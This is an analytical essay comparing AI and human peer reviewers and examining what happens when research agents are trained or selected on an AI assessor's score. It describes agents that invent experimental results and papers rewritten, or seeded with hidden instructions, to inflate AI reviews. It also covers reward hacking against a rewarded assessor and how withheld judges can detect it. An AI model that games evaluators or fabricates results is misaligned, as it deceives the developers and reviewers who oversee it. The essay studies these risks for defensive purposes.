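GPT-5.5 might be biased toward the way AI models write, so King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They also compared reviews of similar length. Turner reports that the AI reviews still rated higher in both comparisons. When King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, they found no fabricated sources, and the AI reviews' rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. King told Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* that they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing,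 and that rapidPeer will now have to change what it does.

Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges compared the reviews without the papers, and so may have rewarded form over substance. GPT-5.5 did make its main comparison without the papers, but Dolan describes a later check in which it also had the full manuscript. It still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, and never preferred the human review in both orders. Musgrave also says the study had no test to separate form from substance, but the restyled human reviews are such a test, at least for wording.

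Musgrave also makes a criticism that is harder to answer. The judges scored the reviews against a rubric, whereas a good human reviewer often picks out only the few things that matter. RapidPeer instructs its reviewers to be comprehensive, which suits a model because it doesn't tire. A conference that needs help deciding whether to accept a paper might rank the same reviews differently.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, passes on further criticisms from researchers on social media: that the sample contains little qualitative work, that a language model generated the dimensions of comparison, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. The second may be overstated, since Dolan describes the dimensions as rapidPeer's own seven areas of evaluation, from which GPT-5.5 chose the ones that applied to each manuscript. The third is serious if it is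 right, because only a specialist can tell whether an objection to the method holds, even though a former editor can recognise a clear and constructive report in almost any field.

The editors' part of the study is also small. If the 30 judgements were independent, a preference rate of 87% would have a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 96%. The real uncertainty is larger, because three people judged the same ten pairs and their judgements were not fully independent. GPT-5.5 picked the AI review every time, so its judgements can't show which human reviews came close.

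King and Worthington state that they did not measure how much the authors' later revisions improved the papers, or how science as a whole would change if journals switched to AI reviewing. Turner adds that they don't claim to have tested the other job of peer review, helping an editor decide what to publish.

King and Worthington did not test gaming either, though they mention manipulation as a known worry about AI reviewers. Their sample consists of ordinary drafts whose authors wanted advice from paid human experts and had no acceptance decision to influence. An AI reviewer can write better reviews than a human on every honest draft and still change its verdict after a rewrite meant to manipulate it.

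### What scientists thought of each criticism

Kim and colleagues got more mixed results. They took 82 papers with public reviewer reports, mostly from *Nature Communications*, and found the preprints posted before review. Three AI agents reviewed these preprints with access to the supplementary files, any code and the web, and each could raise up to five criticisms. The scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviewers, and picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

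| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passes all three at the highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant. In the last column, only GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead of the best human. The other two were ahead by small amounts that could be due to chance.

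The scientists also compared whole reviews. GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the best human review in 48.6% of the assessments, and the other two models' reviews did so in just over 30%. The same experts, judging the same papers, placed GPT-5.2 behind the best human on correctness, ahead on the share of fully useful criticisms, and at best about level on the whole review. If a tester asks only one of these questions, the result will depend on which one.

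The AI reviewers could raise at most five criticisms, while the human reviewers had no limit, and this may explain some of the result. Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, but the last column is a share, so a reviewer allowed only a few points can score higher by leaving out the weak ones. By the published totals, the best human reviewer made about five fully useful criticisms per assessment and GPT-5.2 made about 2.4. An author may well prefer the longer list, even with some weaker points in it.

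These results conflict with King and Worthington's on errors. In their study, the AI's rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 was wrong in 13.8% of its criticisms, compared with 7.7% for the best human reviewer and 20.9% for the worst. King and Worthington tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the fields differ. The two teams may also have counted different things as incorrect, since Kim and colleagues include criticisms that are unclear. Kim and colleagues' figures are the better guide for the natural sciences because specialists in the subfield checked the criticisms, but the figures may not hold for newer models.

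The audit also gives a rough measure of how much the AI reviewers missed. Of the human criticisms that got the top rating on all three questions, a single AI reviewer raised 36% and the three together raised 59%. Human reviewers overlap little with one another too. Another human raised only 26% of all criticisms by a human reviewer, and an AI reviewer raised 27%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reports, and scientists judged 82% of those correct. GPT-5.4 matched the criticisms. It agreed with people on 92.7% of a calibration set, and the published figures correct for its mistakes.

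Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding more people, because AI reviewers repeat each other more. They made the same criticism of the same thing in about 21% of comparisons, against 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Three AI reviewers covered 83% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers had criticised, but only 46% of the criticisms. An audit that records only whether the assessor discussed the right parts of a paper would therefore greatly overstate how many of the human criticisms it found.

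All 82 papers later appeared in a journal, so the sample probably contains few that deserved rejection. The human reports were also public, some of them for years. Kim and colleagues blocked the publishers' websites so that the agents couldn't look up the reports, but the models may already have learned from them in training.

### AI reviews at a conference and at journals

The organisers of AAAI-26 avoided that problem because their system reviewed new submissions during the reviewing period. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that it produced all 22,977 reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. The system checked each paper in five stages, criticised its own draft review and then revised it. It gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

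They then asked authors and committee members to rate human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points that the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to presentation (0.54). On the other three, respondents rated AI reviews as more likely to overemphasise minor issues (0.38), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

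Committee members saw the two kinds of review as complementary. Of those who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in the written comments about the pilot was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. Other commenters found the reviews too long.

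The pilot is good evidence of how participants received the reviews, but weaker evidence of how accurate the reviews were. Everyone knew which review came from the AI, and answering was voluntary. Authors returned 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers. The mix of respondents also differed between the two kinds of review, with authors supplying 65% of the answers about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors are harsher than committee members about reviews in general, the combined figures make the AI look better than it was. The AI's lead was larger among authors, so the separate results for each group are safer to rely on than the combined ones.

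Respondents also had no list of the errors in a paper, so they could credit the AI for what it found but often couldn't know what it had missed. Biswas and colleagues tested for missed errors separately, using 783 planted flaws. The system found 64% overall, but only 45% of those that affected a paper's significance. An earlier stage had caught 53% of the significance flaws, so some findings disappeared when the system wrote the final review. An auditor who can see the intermediate notes can tell whether the system missed a problem or found it and dropped it.

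In the AAAI survey, 61.5% of respondents expected AI reviews to be useful in future, but Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers opposed official AI-generated reviews. One favourable survey therefore doesn't show that a research community approves of official AI reviews, since people can find a review useful and still not want a conference to issue it.

King and Worthington summarise two comparisons of human and AI reviews at journals, with opposite results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both results could be right, because the first is about the content of the reports and the second is about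 editors' ratings of them, but neither shows how often the criticisms were true.

### What auditors miss

Readers tend to favour longer reviews, even when the extra text adds nothing. In a randomised trial, *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg et al., 2025), evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews padded with uninformative text. This matters for every preference study in which the AI wrote more, and for the ICLR 2025 feedback trial, whose revised reviews were longer. King and Worthington reasonably control for this by comparing reviews of similar length. A claim check is less exposed to this bias because length alone doesn't make a criticism correct.

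Experts also miss errors. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers of medical papers found on average 27% of the errors researchers had planted in three clinical trial reports. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a new preprint in which 15 language models took the same test, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%. Nihar Shah points out that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the human reviewers, because a language model doesn't stop after finding an error. The 2008 reviewers weren't told to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first one that justified rejection.

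A clean audit is weaker evidence if the auditors miss errors. If they notice only 27% of the serious errors the assessor let through, then 60 clean cases rule out only rates above 18%, rather than above 5%. Auditors who know they are looking for errors should do better, and if they notice 70%, the limit is about 7%. A tester can measure the share they notice by mixing in some papers with planted errors and counting how many of those errors they find. Without such papers, a clean audit could mean that the assessor is good or that the auditors are inattentive.

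An expert who sees one paper at a time can't detect some faults. Baumann and colleagues found that a reviewer built on a Claude model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. A question that begins this way can be reasonable for any single paper, and an auditor might mark it as correct and useful. Only someone who compares reviews of many papers would notice that the assessor repeats it so often. Before the audit, the tester can search all the reviews for repeated phrases and show the auditors how often each one occurs.

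The largest gap in a human audit is detecting manipulation. If authors have manipulated 1% of submissions, a random sample of 60 has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. If it includes one, the auditor may not notice, because a rewritten paper looks like any other well-written paper. In Baumann and colleagues' test, rewriting raised scores by about half a point on average. Two human reviewers of the same paper often differ by more than that, so an auditor who sees only one version could not detect the rise. An auditor who works from a printout also cannot find a hidden instruction.

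An audit can cover manipulation only if the tester includes manipulated papers. Some papers should appear both in their original form and as a copy with rewritten framing or a hidden instruction, and different experts should see each version. The experts then check whether the paper's evidence supports each strength the assessor praised and whether the assessor's criticisms are right. Most audits concentrate on criticisms, but in the rewriting experiments by Yang and colleagues, the praise changed more reliably than the criticism.

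## Using the score to train or select research agents

An auditor samples papers written mostly for human readers. But once developers use an assessor's score to improve a research agent, the score starts to influence the papers being assessed. Developers can select the highest-scoring of many papers or of several versions of the agent. They can also use the score as a reward in training, as with the models that learn to write reviews.

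Using the score to train or select research agents is the hardest test of an assessor. An agent can submit thousands of papers, and both training and selection favour anything that raises the score, whether it's a better control experiment or a phrase that the assessor overrates. The agent also controls more than the software in the rewriting experiments, which mostly had to leave the data and results unchanged. It decides which experiments to run and which results to report, and it can make up results if nobody checks.

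### A reviewer model as the reward

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, built an early version of this loop from open models that are now long out of date. One model, also called CycleResearcher, writes papers, and another, CycleReviewer, scores them. A round of training has four steps:

1. CycleResearcher receives lists of references with their abstracts, taken from recent machine-learning papers, and writes three papers from each list.
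2. CycleReviewer reviews each paper in the role of several reviewers and averages their scores.
3. The software pairs the highest-scoring of the three papers with the lowest-scoring one.
4. Training makes CycleResearcher more likely to write the higher-scoring paper, and the next round starts from the changed model.

There were 4,152 lists, and each round used a third of them, so CycleReviewer scored about 4,150 papers per round. The main part of the quantity that training minimises is

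loss = −log σ( (β/|w|) × log π(w) − (β/|l|) × log π(l) − γ )

Here w is the higher-scoring paper, l is the lower-scoring one, and |w| and |l| are their lengths. π is the probability that CycleResearcher assigns to a text, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets the scale, and γ sets the margin by which the model should prefer w. The formula uses the scores only to determine which paper is w, so if w scored higher because of its wording, training reinforces that wording.

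Weng and colleagues state that they had CycleResearcher invent its experimental results to save time. The reward couldn't depend on whether a method worked, so CycleResearcher could learn to describe convincing experiments but not which experiments succeed.

Three researchers in natural language processing later rated some of the papers under ICLR's guidelines. Each read ten papers by CycleResearcher, every one picked by CycleReviewer from 100 candidates, and ten by an early version of The AI Scientist.

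| Papers | CycleReviewer's average score | Human average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| CycleResearcher, without selection | 5.36 | Not measured |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |

Training with the reward raised CycleResearcher's score only from 5.12 to 5.36, but picking the best of 100 papers raised it to 7.02. CycleReviewer scored the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted conference papers, but human reviewers scored them 1.6 points below.

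The human scores for accepted papers come from ICLR's own reviewers, who may have been more generous than the three experts. The experts rated only selected papers, so we can't tell from their score of 4.8 whether selection helped a little or not at all. Like CycleReviewer, they rated CycleResearcher's papers higher than The AI Scientist's. But they saw only the main text, from which they couldn't tell whether anyone had run the experiments.

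### How much merit selection adds

The notation from the first section, S = M + P + ε, gives an idea of what to expect from selection. Suppose that merit M accounts for a quarter of the variance in scores, that presentation P and noise ε account for the rest, and that all three are independent and normally distributed. If a paper's score is one standard deviation above average, its expected merit is above average by

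var(M) / var(S) = 1/4

of a standard deviation of the score. The best of 20 papers scores about 1.87 standard deviations above average, so its expected gain in merit is 1.87/4, or 0.47 on the same scale.

| Papers to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in merit | Gain in presentation and noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.47 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.63 | 1.88 |
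| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.81 | 2.43 |

Choosing papers by such a score still improves merit, by about half of the 0.93 points that a perfect judge would gain from the same 20 papers. But that is only about a quarter of the 1.87-point rise in score. If the same proportions held for CycleResearcher, only about 0.4 of the 1.66 points gained by choosing from 100 papers would be merit.

Reviewing the winner again would remove only the gain from noise, as in the rewriting experiments. If presentation accounts for half of the variance and noise for a quarter, the score of the winner of 20 falls from 1.87 to 1.40 on re-review, and two thirds of the remaining 1.40 comes from presentation.

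Training on pairs has the same weakness. Under these assumptions, when software pairs the highest-scoring of three papers with the lowest-scoring, the higher-scoring paper has less merit in about a quarter of the pairs.

The normal model also favors large searches, because it assumes that a bigger pool always increases the winner's merit. Suppose instead that one paper in 100 contains a trick, such as an exaggerated result, that adds three standard deviations to the score and nothing to merit. A pool of 20 papers has an 18% chance of including at least one with the trick. In a pool of 1,000, about ten have it, and one of those ten nearly always wins. The winner's merit is then only about 0.4 above average, which is half the figure in the table and slightly less than selection from 20 papers without the trick would give. A larger search can therefore raise the score a great deal without improving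 the science.

### Rising scores for The AI Scientist

Lu and colleagues optimized much less against their Automated Reviewer. They didn't train The AI Scientist on its scores, and other models chose which experiments to continue. Across versions of the agent, papers scored higher when the underlying language model was newer, and the model's release date explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Scores also rose with the agent's budget for experiments, in a comparison of 30 papers at each budget. Lu and colleagues infer from the first trend that future versions will be substantially more capable.

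As a human check, the team submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. They picked the papers by hand for fit with the topic, working code and correct formatting, but did not edit them. The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell below it. The team withdrew the top-scoring paper, as agreed beforehand, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise.

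The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. Three typical submissions to this workshop would produce one acceptance or none about 22% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent compares with the workshop's other authors. The team's own review is more informative about the upper limit, because they judged one paper good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

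These human verdicts all concern one version of the agent, so they show roughly how good its best papers were in 2025, but not whether papers had improved as much as the scores suggest. To check the trend, human reviewers would have to score a mix of undated papers written with older and newer models.

### AI-written papers and AI reviewers

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) compare AI and human verdicts more directly in *LLM-REVal*. They took 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics and had an agent write a paper from each one's keywords. As in CycleResearcher, the agent made up its results, predicting them instead of running experiments. A review system built on a DeepSeek model then scored all 200 papers and accepted those with an average score of at least 6.

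It accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. The average scores were much closer, at 6.21 and 5.94. So many papers scored near the cut-off that a difference of 0.28 points in average score produced a gap of 29 percentage points in acceptance rate.

The same system had done fairly well on human-written papers. It matched ICLR's decision for about 74% of a separate sample, and its scores correlated with human scores at 0.50. If human scores measured merit perfectly, merit would account for a quarter of the variance in the system's scores, as in the arithmetic above. However, the sample left out papers with middling scores, which inflates both figures. An assessor can evidently pass a test on past decisions and still favour papers by a machine that has no results.

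To test whether the AI-written papers were better, Li, Gu and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead. Thirteen people with at least graduate-level training in computer science compared the papers, two people to each pair, without knowing who had written them. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgements and the AI-written paper in 10, and called the other 3 ties.

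A split of 17 to 10 could easily be chance, so it doesn't prove that the human-written papers were better. But it is evidence against the AI reviewer, which had preferred the AI-written paper in all 15 pairs. However, the pairs with the largest gaps are also the ones where noise probably favored the AI-written paper most, so the reviewer's preference may be better founded in the other pairs. Six of the 13 judges had never reviewed a paper, and three were co-authors of the study. The team had removed the figures and appendices from the human-written papers to hide who wrote them, which if anything put those papers at a disadvantage.

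In the simulation, the agent also revised rejected papers in response to the reviews, which is a simple form of optimisation. All 22 rejected AI-written papers passed within two rounds of revision. After the first round, 117 of the original criticisms no longer appeared in the reviews. Two co-authors compared the relevant passages and agreed that the text had improved for 81 of these criticisms. The other 36 (31%) disappeared without an improvement that both co-authors could see, although random variation between reviews may explain some of these. Another 56 criticisms, such as requests for comparisons with other methods, remained because rewording could not answer them.

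### Two research questions with known experts

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested much newer agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. One of each submission's authors, who knew the topic unusually well, then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. Both graders rejected the papers, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

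The agents could also consult AI reviewers. One was a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. Over about 15 rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, though it mostly gave "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave the outside tool's verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An agent with access to several assessors can gain from the most lenient one even if none of them is easy to manipulate.

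The AI reviews identified many of the faults that the experts considered decisive, such as hand-picked or artificial data, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats without changing the direction of their research, which made the papers more honest but no more useful.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI judge of research could drive fast progress through reinforcement learning. Their results can't show whether their AI reviewers were reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right. Having the same AI reviewers read the original authors' papers would have helped distinguish between these two possibilities.

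The team found no significant cheating in the agents' logs. The agents started with appealing claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. That is encouraging, but the agents weren't trained on the reviewers' scores, so it doesn't show how they would behave after being rewarded for thousands of papers.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them, and they had answered the same questions themselves in a different way. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon undergo runaway self-improvement. These factors could have biased the grading, but bias is unlikely to explain the whole result because the agents' own AI reviewer found many of the same faults.

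### Keeping some judges out of the loop

A developer who trains on an assessor's score needs other judges whose verdicts never enter the reward. Ideally there are two: a second automated assessor, which is cheap enough to run often, and a panel of human experts. The test has the following steps:

1. Before training starts, the developer fixes a set of research topics and saves the original agent.
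2. At regular points in training, the current agent writes a paper on each topic, without any selection.
3. The rewarded assessor and the withheld one score all the papers. The panel scores a random sample from all the saved versions, mixed together so that nobody can tell early papers from late ones.
4. The developer plots the withheld assessor's and the panel's scores against the rewarded score, and stops when the panel's score no longer rises.

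Invented figures for such a run show how the scores might separate:

| Point in training | Rewarded assessor | Withheld assessor | Human panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

The developer should keep the agent from point 2, because after that point the rewarded score rises another 1.5 points while the panel's score falls. A growing gap between the two scores isn't by itself a reason to stop. By the selection arithmetic, the rewarded score should rise faster than merit even while the science is improving.

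In this example, training would have continued because the withheld assessor shares some of the rewarded assessor's preferences. Such overlap is a realistic risk. When Li, Gu and colleagues repeated their comparison on three topics with reviewer models from other companies, a ChatGPT model scored AI-written papers 0.18 points higher than human-written ones, and a Gemini model scored them 0.35 points higher. A withheld assessor is more useful if it is also given different evidence, such as the agent's code and experiment logs.

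The panel's scores are noisy. If expert scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the panel gives one score to each of 36 papers per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 0.7 points. The table's fall from 5.1 to 4.6 would be within that margin. The developer should therefore leave plenty of training between panels, and require evidence that the score has risen rather than wait for proof that it has fallen.

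If the developer changes the reward whenever a withheld judge gives the agent low scores, they are indirectly selecting the agent to score well with that judge too. The judge then becomes less useful as an independent check, so one panel of judges should stay unused until the end.

Weng and colleagues came close to this procedure, since their three experts had no part in the reward. But the experts scored papers only once, after training and selection, so their ratings can't show when the two scores began to diverge. Lu and colleagues also collected human verdicts at only one point. A later survey by Wang and colleagues strengthens the case for tracking both scores during training. They conclude that one-off tests can overestimate an AI reviewer's reliability once authors can query it and adapt, as an agent in training does in every round.

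### Rewards that software can check

Developers can avoid some of these problems by rewarding results that software can verify. Kirgis and colleagues list many evaluations of this kind, including MLE-Bench, in which agents enter 75 data-science competitions, and PostTrainBench, in which they have a fixed time to improve small language models. Persuasive writing doesn't help in either. But this approach works only when someone can specify a measure of success in advance, which excludes choosing a worthwhile question or deciding what evidence would settle it.

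| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rerunning the paper's code | The code produces the reported numbers | Whether the experiment was a fair test, and which runs the agent left out |
| Testing a method on data the agent can't see | The method works on that data | Whether it works for the stated reason, or on other data |
| Checking a formal proof by computer | The conclusion follows from the premises | Whether the formal statement means what the paper says, and whether it matters |

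A rerun would have stopped every paper by the agents in *CycleResearcher* and *LLM-REVal*, since there were no experiments to repeat. It would not stop the invented chest X-ray paper, whose flawed data split would produce 94% accuracy again.

A rerun can also reproduce a lucky result. Suppose an agent trains the same system 20 times with different random starting values, and accuracy varies with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The best run will typically be about 0.9 points above the average even though the system hasn't improved. Repeating that run with the same starting values gives the same accuracy, so the check needs new ones.

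The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote a script to reproduce every result in their two papers, but the experts rejected both. The experts objected mainly to the choice of data and to conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments, and rerunning the script would not reveal either problem.

A developer can still make passing such checks a condition for any reward. This is safer than adding points for passing, which could let a persuasive paper make up for a failed rerun with a higher score from the reviewer model. The reviewer model's score still determines which passing papers the agent learns from, so the withheld judges remain necessary.

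## Deciding what the assessor may influence

How much testing an assessor needs depends on what its output can change and whether a person can still correct a mistake. A developer who finds that a reward has gone wrong can go back to an earlier version of the agent, but a conference can't easily reverse decisions it has announced.

### Uses and the tests they need

In the table below, each use also needs the tests listed for the uses above it.

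| Use | Further tests to pass | What a failure costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private feedback to authors | Experts check a random sample of criticisms | Authors waste time on false criticisms, or trust a clean report on a flawed paper |
| Checks of references and statistics | Planted errors of the kinds the tool should find, with false alarms counted per paper | A missed error stays in the paper; a false alarm that nobody checks becomes an accusation |
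| Labelled extra review without a score | Hidden instructions; rewritten papers, comparing the praise as well as the criticism | Reviewers and area chairs adopt wrong criticisms or undeserved praise |
| Triage | Held-out decisions, especially the false negative rate; human reviews of a random sample of the papers it would stop | A good paper never reaches an expert |
| Counted score | Rewritten papers scored by experts too; a trial in which area chairs decide with and without the score | Papers tuned to the assessor displace others near the cut-off |
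| Final decision | All of these again after every change to the system, and a working appeal to a person | No later step corrects a mistake, and the same mistake can recur across the whole conference |

Private feedback is already in use. Li and colleagues mention ICML 2026's Paper Assistant Tool, which gave authors AI comments before the deadline.

Even a tool that only reports which checks a paper passed can change what researchers do. The blog post *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) gives the example of preregistration and sensitivity tests. These are useful habits, but once every paper is required to include them, authors concentrate on looking rigorous and neglect theory and exploratory work, which earn no credit. An organiser can limit this effect by checking only for what would be a defect in any paper, such as a reference to a publication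 that doesn't exist.

### How inflation reaches a decision

Suppose a rewrite raises a paper's AI score by 1.2 points, about the average gain in the largest rewriting effect described earlier. If the AI score is one of four equally weighted scores, the paper's average rises by 0.3 points. If triage uses only the AI score, the full 1.2 points count.

An invented example shows how this affects other authors. A conference has 1,000 submissions and passes the half with the highest scores. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Some authors tune the text of 200 papers to the assessor, and these papers are otherwise no better or worse than the rest.

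| | Nobody tunes | AI score is one of four (+0.3) | AI score alone (+1.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned papers that pass | 50% | 59% | 84% |
| Other papers that pass | 50% | 48% | 42% |
| Other papers displaced | 0 | 19 | 68 |

Human experts still read every paper that passes triage, so they can reject the tuned ones. But they never see the 68 papers that triage stopped, so they can't reverse those rejections. A safer form of triage would send low-scoring papers to an extra human reader instead of rejecting them.

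The arithmetic for the counted score is correct only if the AI review affects nothing but its own score. If three human reviewers read it and each raises their score by 0.2 points, the average rises by 0.45 instead of 0.3. Leaving the score out of the AI review doesn't prevent this. Collecting the human reviews before anyone sees the AI review would help more, although reviewers could still change their scores during the discussion.

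### Evidence that AI reviews sway people

At ICLR 2024, some reviewers used language models on their own initiative, so whether a paper got an AI-assisted review was partly a matter of luck. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used this chance variation to estimate the effect on scores and decisions. They ran a commercial detector over all 28,028 reviews and estimated that at least 15.8% were AI-assisted, using reviews from before ChatGPT to correct for false alarms. When an AI-assisted review and a human review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time. On average, AI-assisted scores were 0.14 points higher.

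To measure the effect on decisions, they matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. The two papers had the same number of reviews and the same scores on all but one. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Where the shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, 73.6% of the papers with only human reviews were accepted, and the rate was 4.9 points higher for papers with an AI-assisted review.

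Both estimates are imprecise. The reported p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.4 to 5.8 points for the first and 0.6 to 9.2 points for the second. The second also comes from one of seven score ranges, though an effect was most likely in that range.

The study doesn't isolate persuasion either, because the matching leaves out the AI-assisted review's own score, so some of the difference in acceptance comes from a higher score. That effect looks too small to explain the whole difference. A rise of 0.14 points in one of four scores raises the average by 0.035, so each point of average score would have to raise the chance of acceptance by almost 90 percentage points. This is possible close to the cut-off but not across all papers. Persuasive text, chance, or differences between the papers that the matching missed could account for the rest. The matching could also hide some of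 the review's influence, because it holds the other reviewers' scores fixed and so removes any effect the review had on them.

The people who submitted these reviews were responsible for them, and a review labelled as AI-generated may carry less weight. Few of the committee members who answered the AAAI-26 survey said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

Li and colleagues argue that inflated AI reviews could bias area chairs and turn some rejections into acceptances. They infer this from the size of the score changes. Their study included no area chairs, human or model-simulated, so it did not measure this effect.

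Baumann and colleagues cite studies of data annotation and programming in which seeing a model's output changed what people produced. They also describe two experiments at 2026 conferences. NeurIPS randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, with a language model they can use freely, or with structured AI assistance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which group they came from. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to the human reviewers, and asks them how accurate and relevant the AI reviews were. The NeurIPS design could show whether assistance improves reviews. An organiser could test how an AI score changes decisions by showing area chairs the score for a random selection of papers and comparing the outcomes with those for the other papers.

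### One shared assessor and many fallible people

An AI reviewer as accurate as a human one could still make a conference's decisions worse if it makes the same mistakes on every paper. Baumann and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing the texts of reviews. AI reviews of the same paper resembled one another more than human reviews did. Standard summaries don't explain the gap, because it grew when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions.

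They also compared reviews of different papers:

| Reviews compared | Average similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Human reviews of the 60 sampled papers | 0.470 |
| New reviews by a Claude model | 0.553 |
| New reviews by GPT-5.1 | 0.646 |
| ICLR 2026 reviews classed as fully AI-generated | 0.486 |
| All other ICLR 2026 reviews | 0.467 |

The gap is much smaller in the last two rows, probably because many people produced the real AI-generated reviews, using different models and prompts. The new reviews all came from one reviewing program. A single person who reviewed 60 papers would presumably repeat some favourite questions too, so the upper rows partly compare one reviewer with many. But the same would happen at a conference that used one assessor for every submission. The measure responds to shared wording as well as shared content, so it can't show how often two reviews make the same mistake.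 Kim and colleagues, who compared the criticisms themselves, also conclude that a panel of AI reviewers would probably narrow the range of perspectives.

Baumann and colleagues argue that mistakes by people with different expertise partly cancel out when a conference combines their reviews, whereas models trained on similar data tend to share their mistakes. If each of n reviewers has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is

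σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The average of four independent reviewers' scores has a variance of σ²/4. If the scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.625σ², and adding reviewers cannot bring it below 0.5σ².

Shared weaknesses also make gaming easier. Suppose a trick fools any given reviewer 10% of the time. The chance that it fools at least three of four independent reviewers is 0.37%. If the four are copies of one assessor that react identically, the chance is 10%. An author who can run the assessor privately can also keep trying until the trick works, which they can't do with anonymous reviewers.

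Baumann and colleagues expect papers to become more alike as well. The average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after rewriting. They report 6,903 pairs from 60 papers, but 60 papers can form only 1,770 pairs, so it is unclear which versions they compared.

Human review also has serious faults. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues collect much of the evidence in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*. Agreement between reviewers of journal manuscripts averages about 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one experiment, reviewers found on average two of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. When reviewers at a computer science conference could see who had written a paper, the odds of a favourable recommendation were 1.63 times as high for famous authors and 2.10 times as high for authors from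 prestigious companies. Reviewers also rated the same content lower when its English did not sound native. Porsdam Mann and colleagues conclude that any AI tool should be compared with this record and not with an ideal of peer review.

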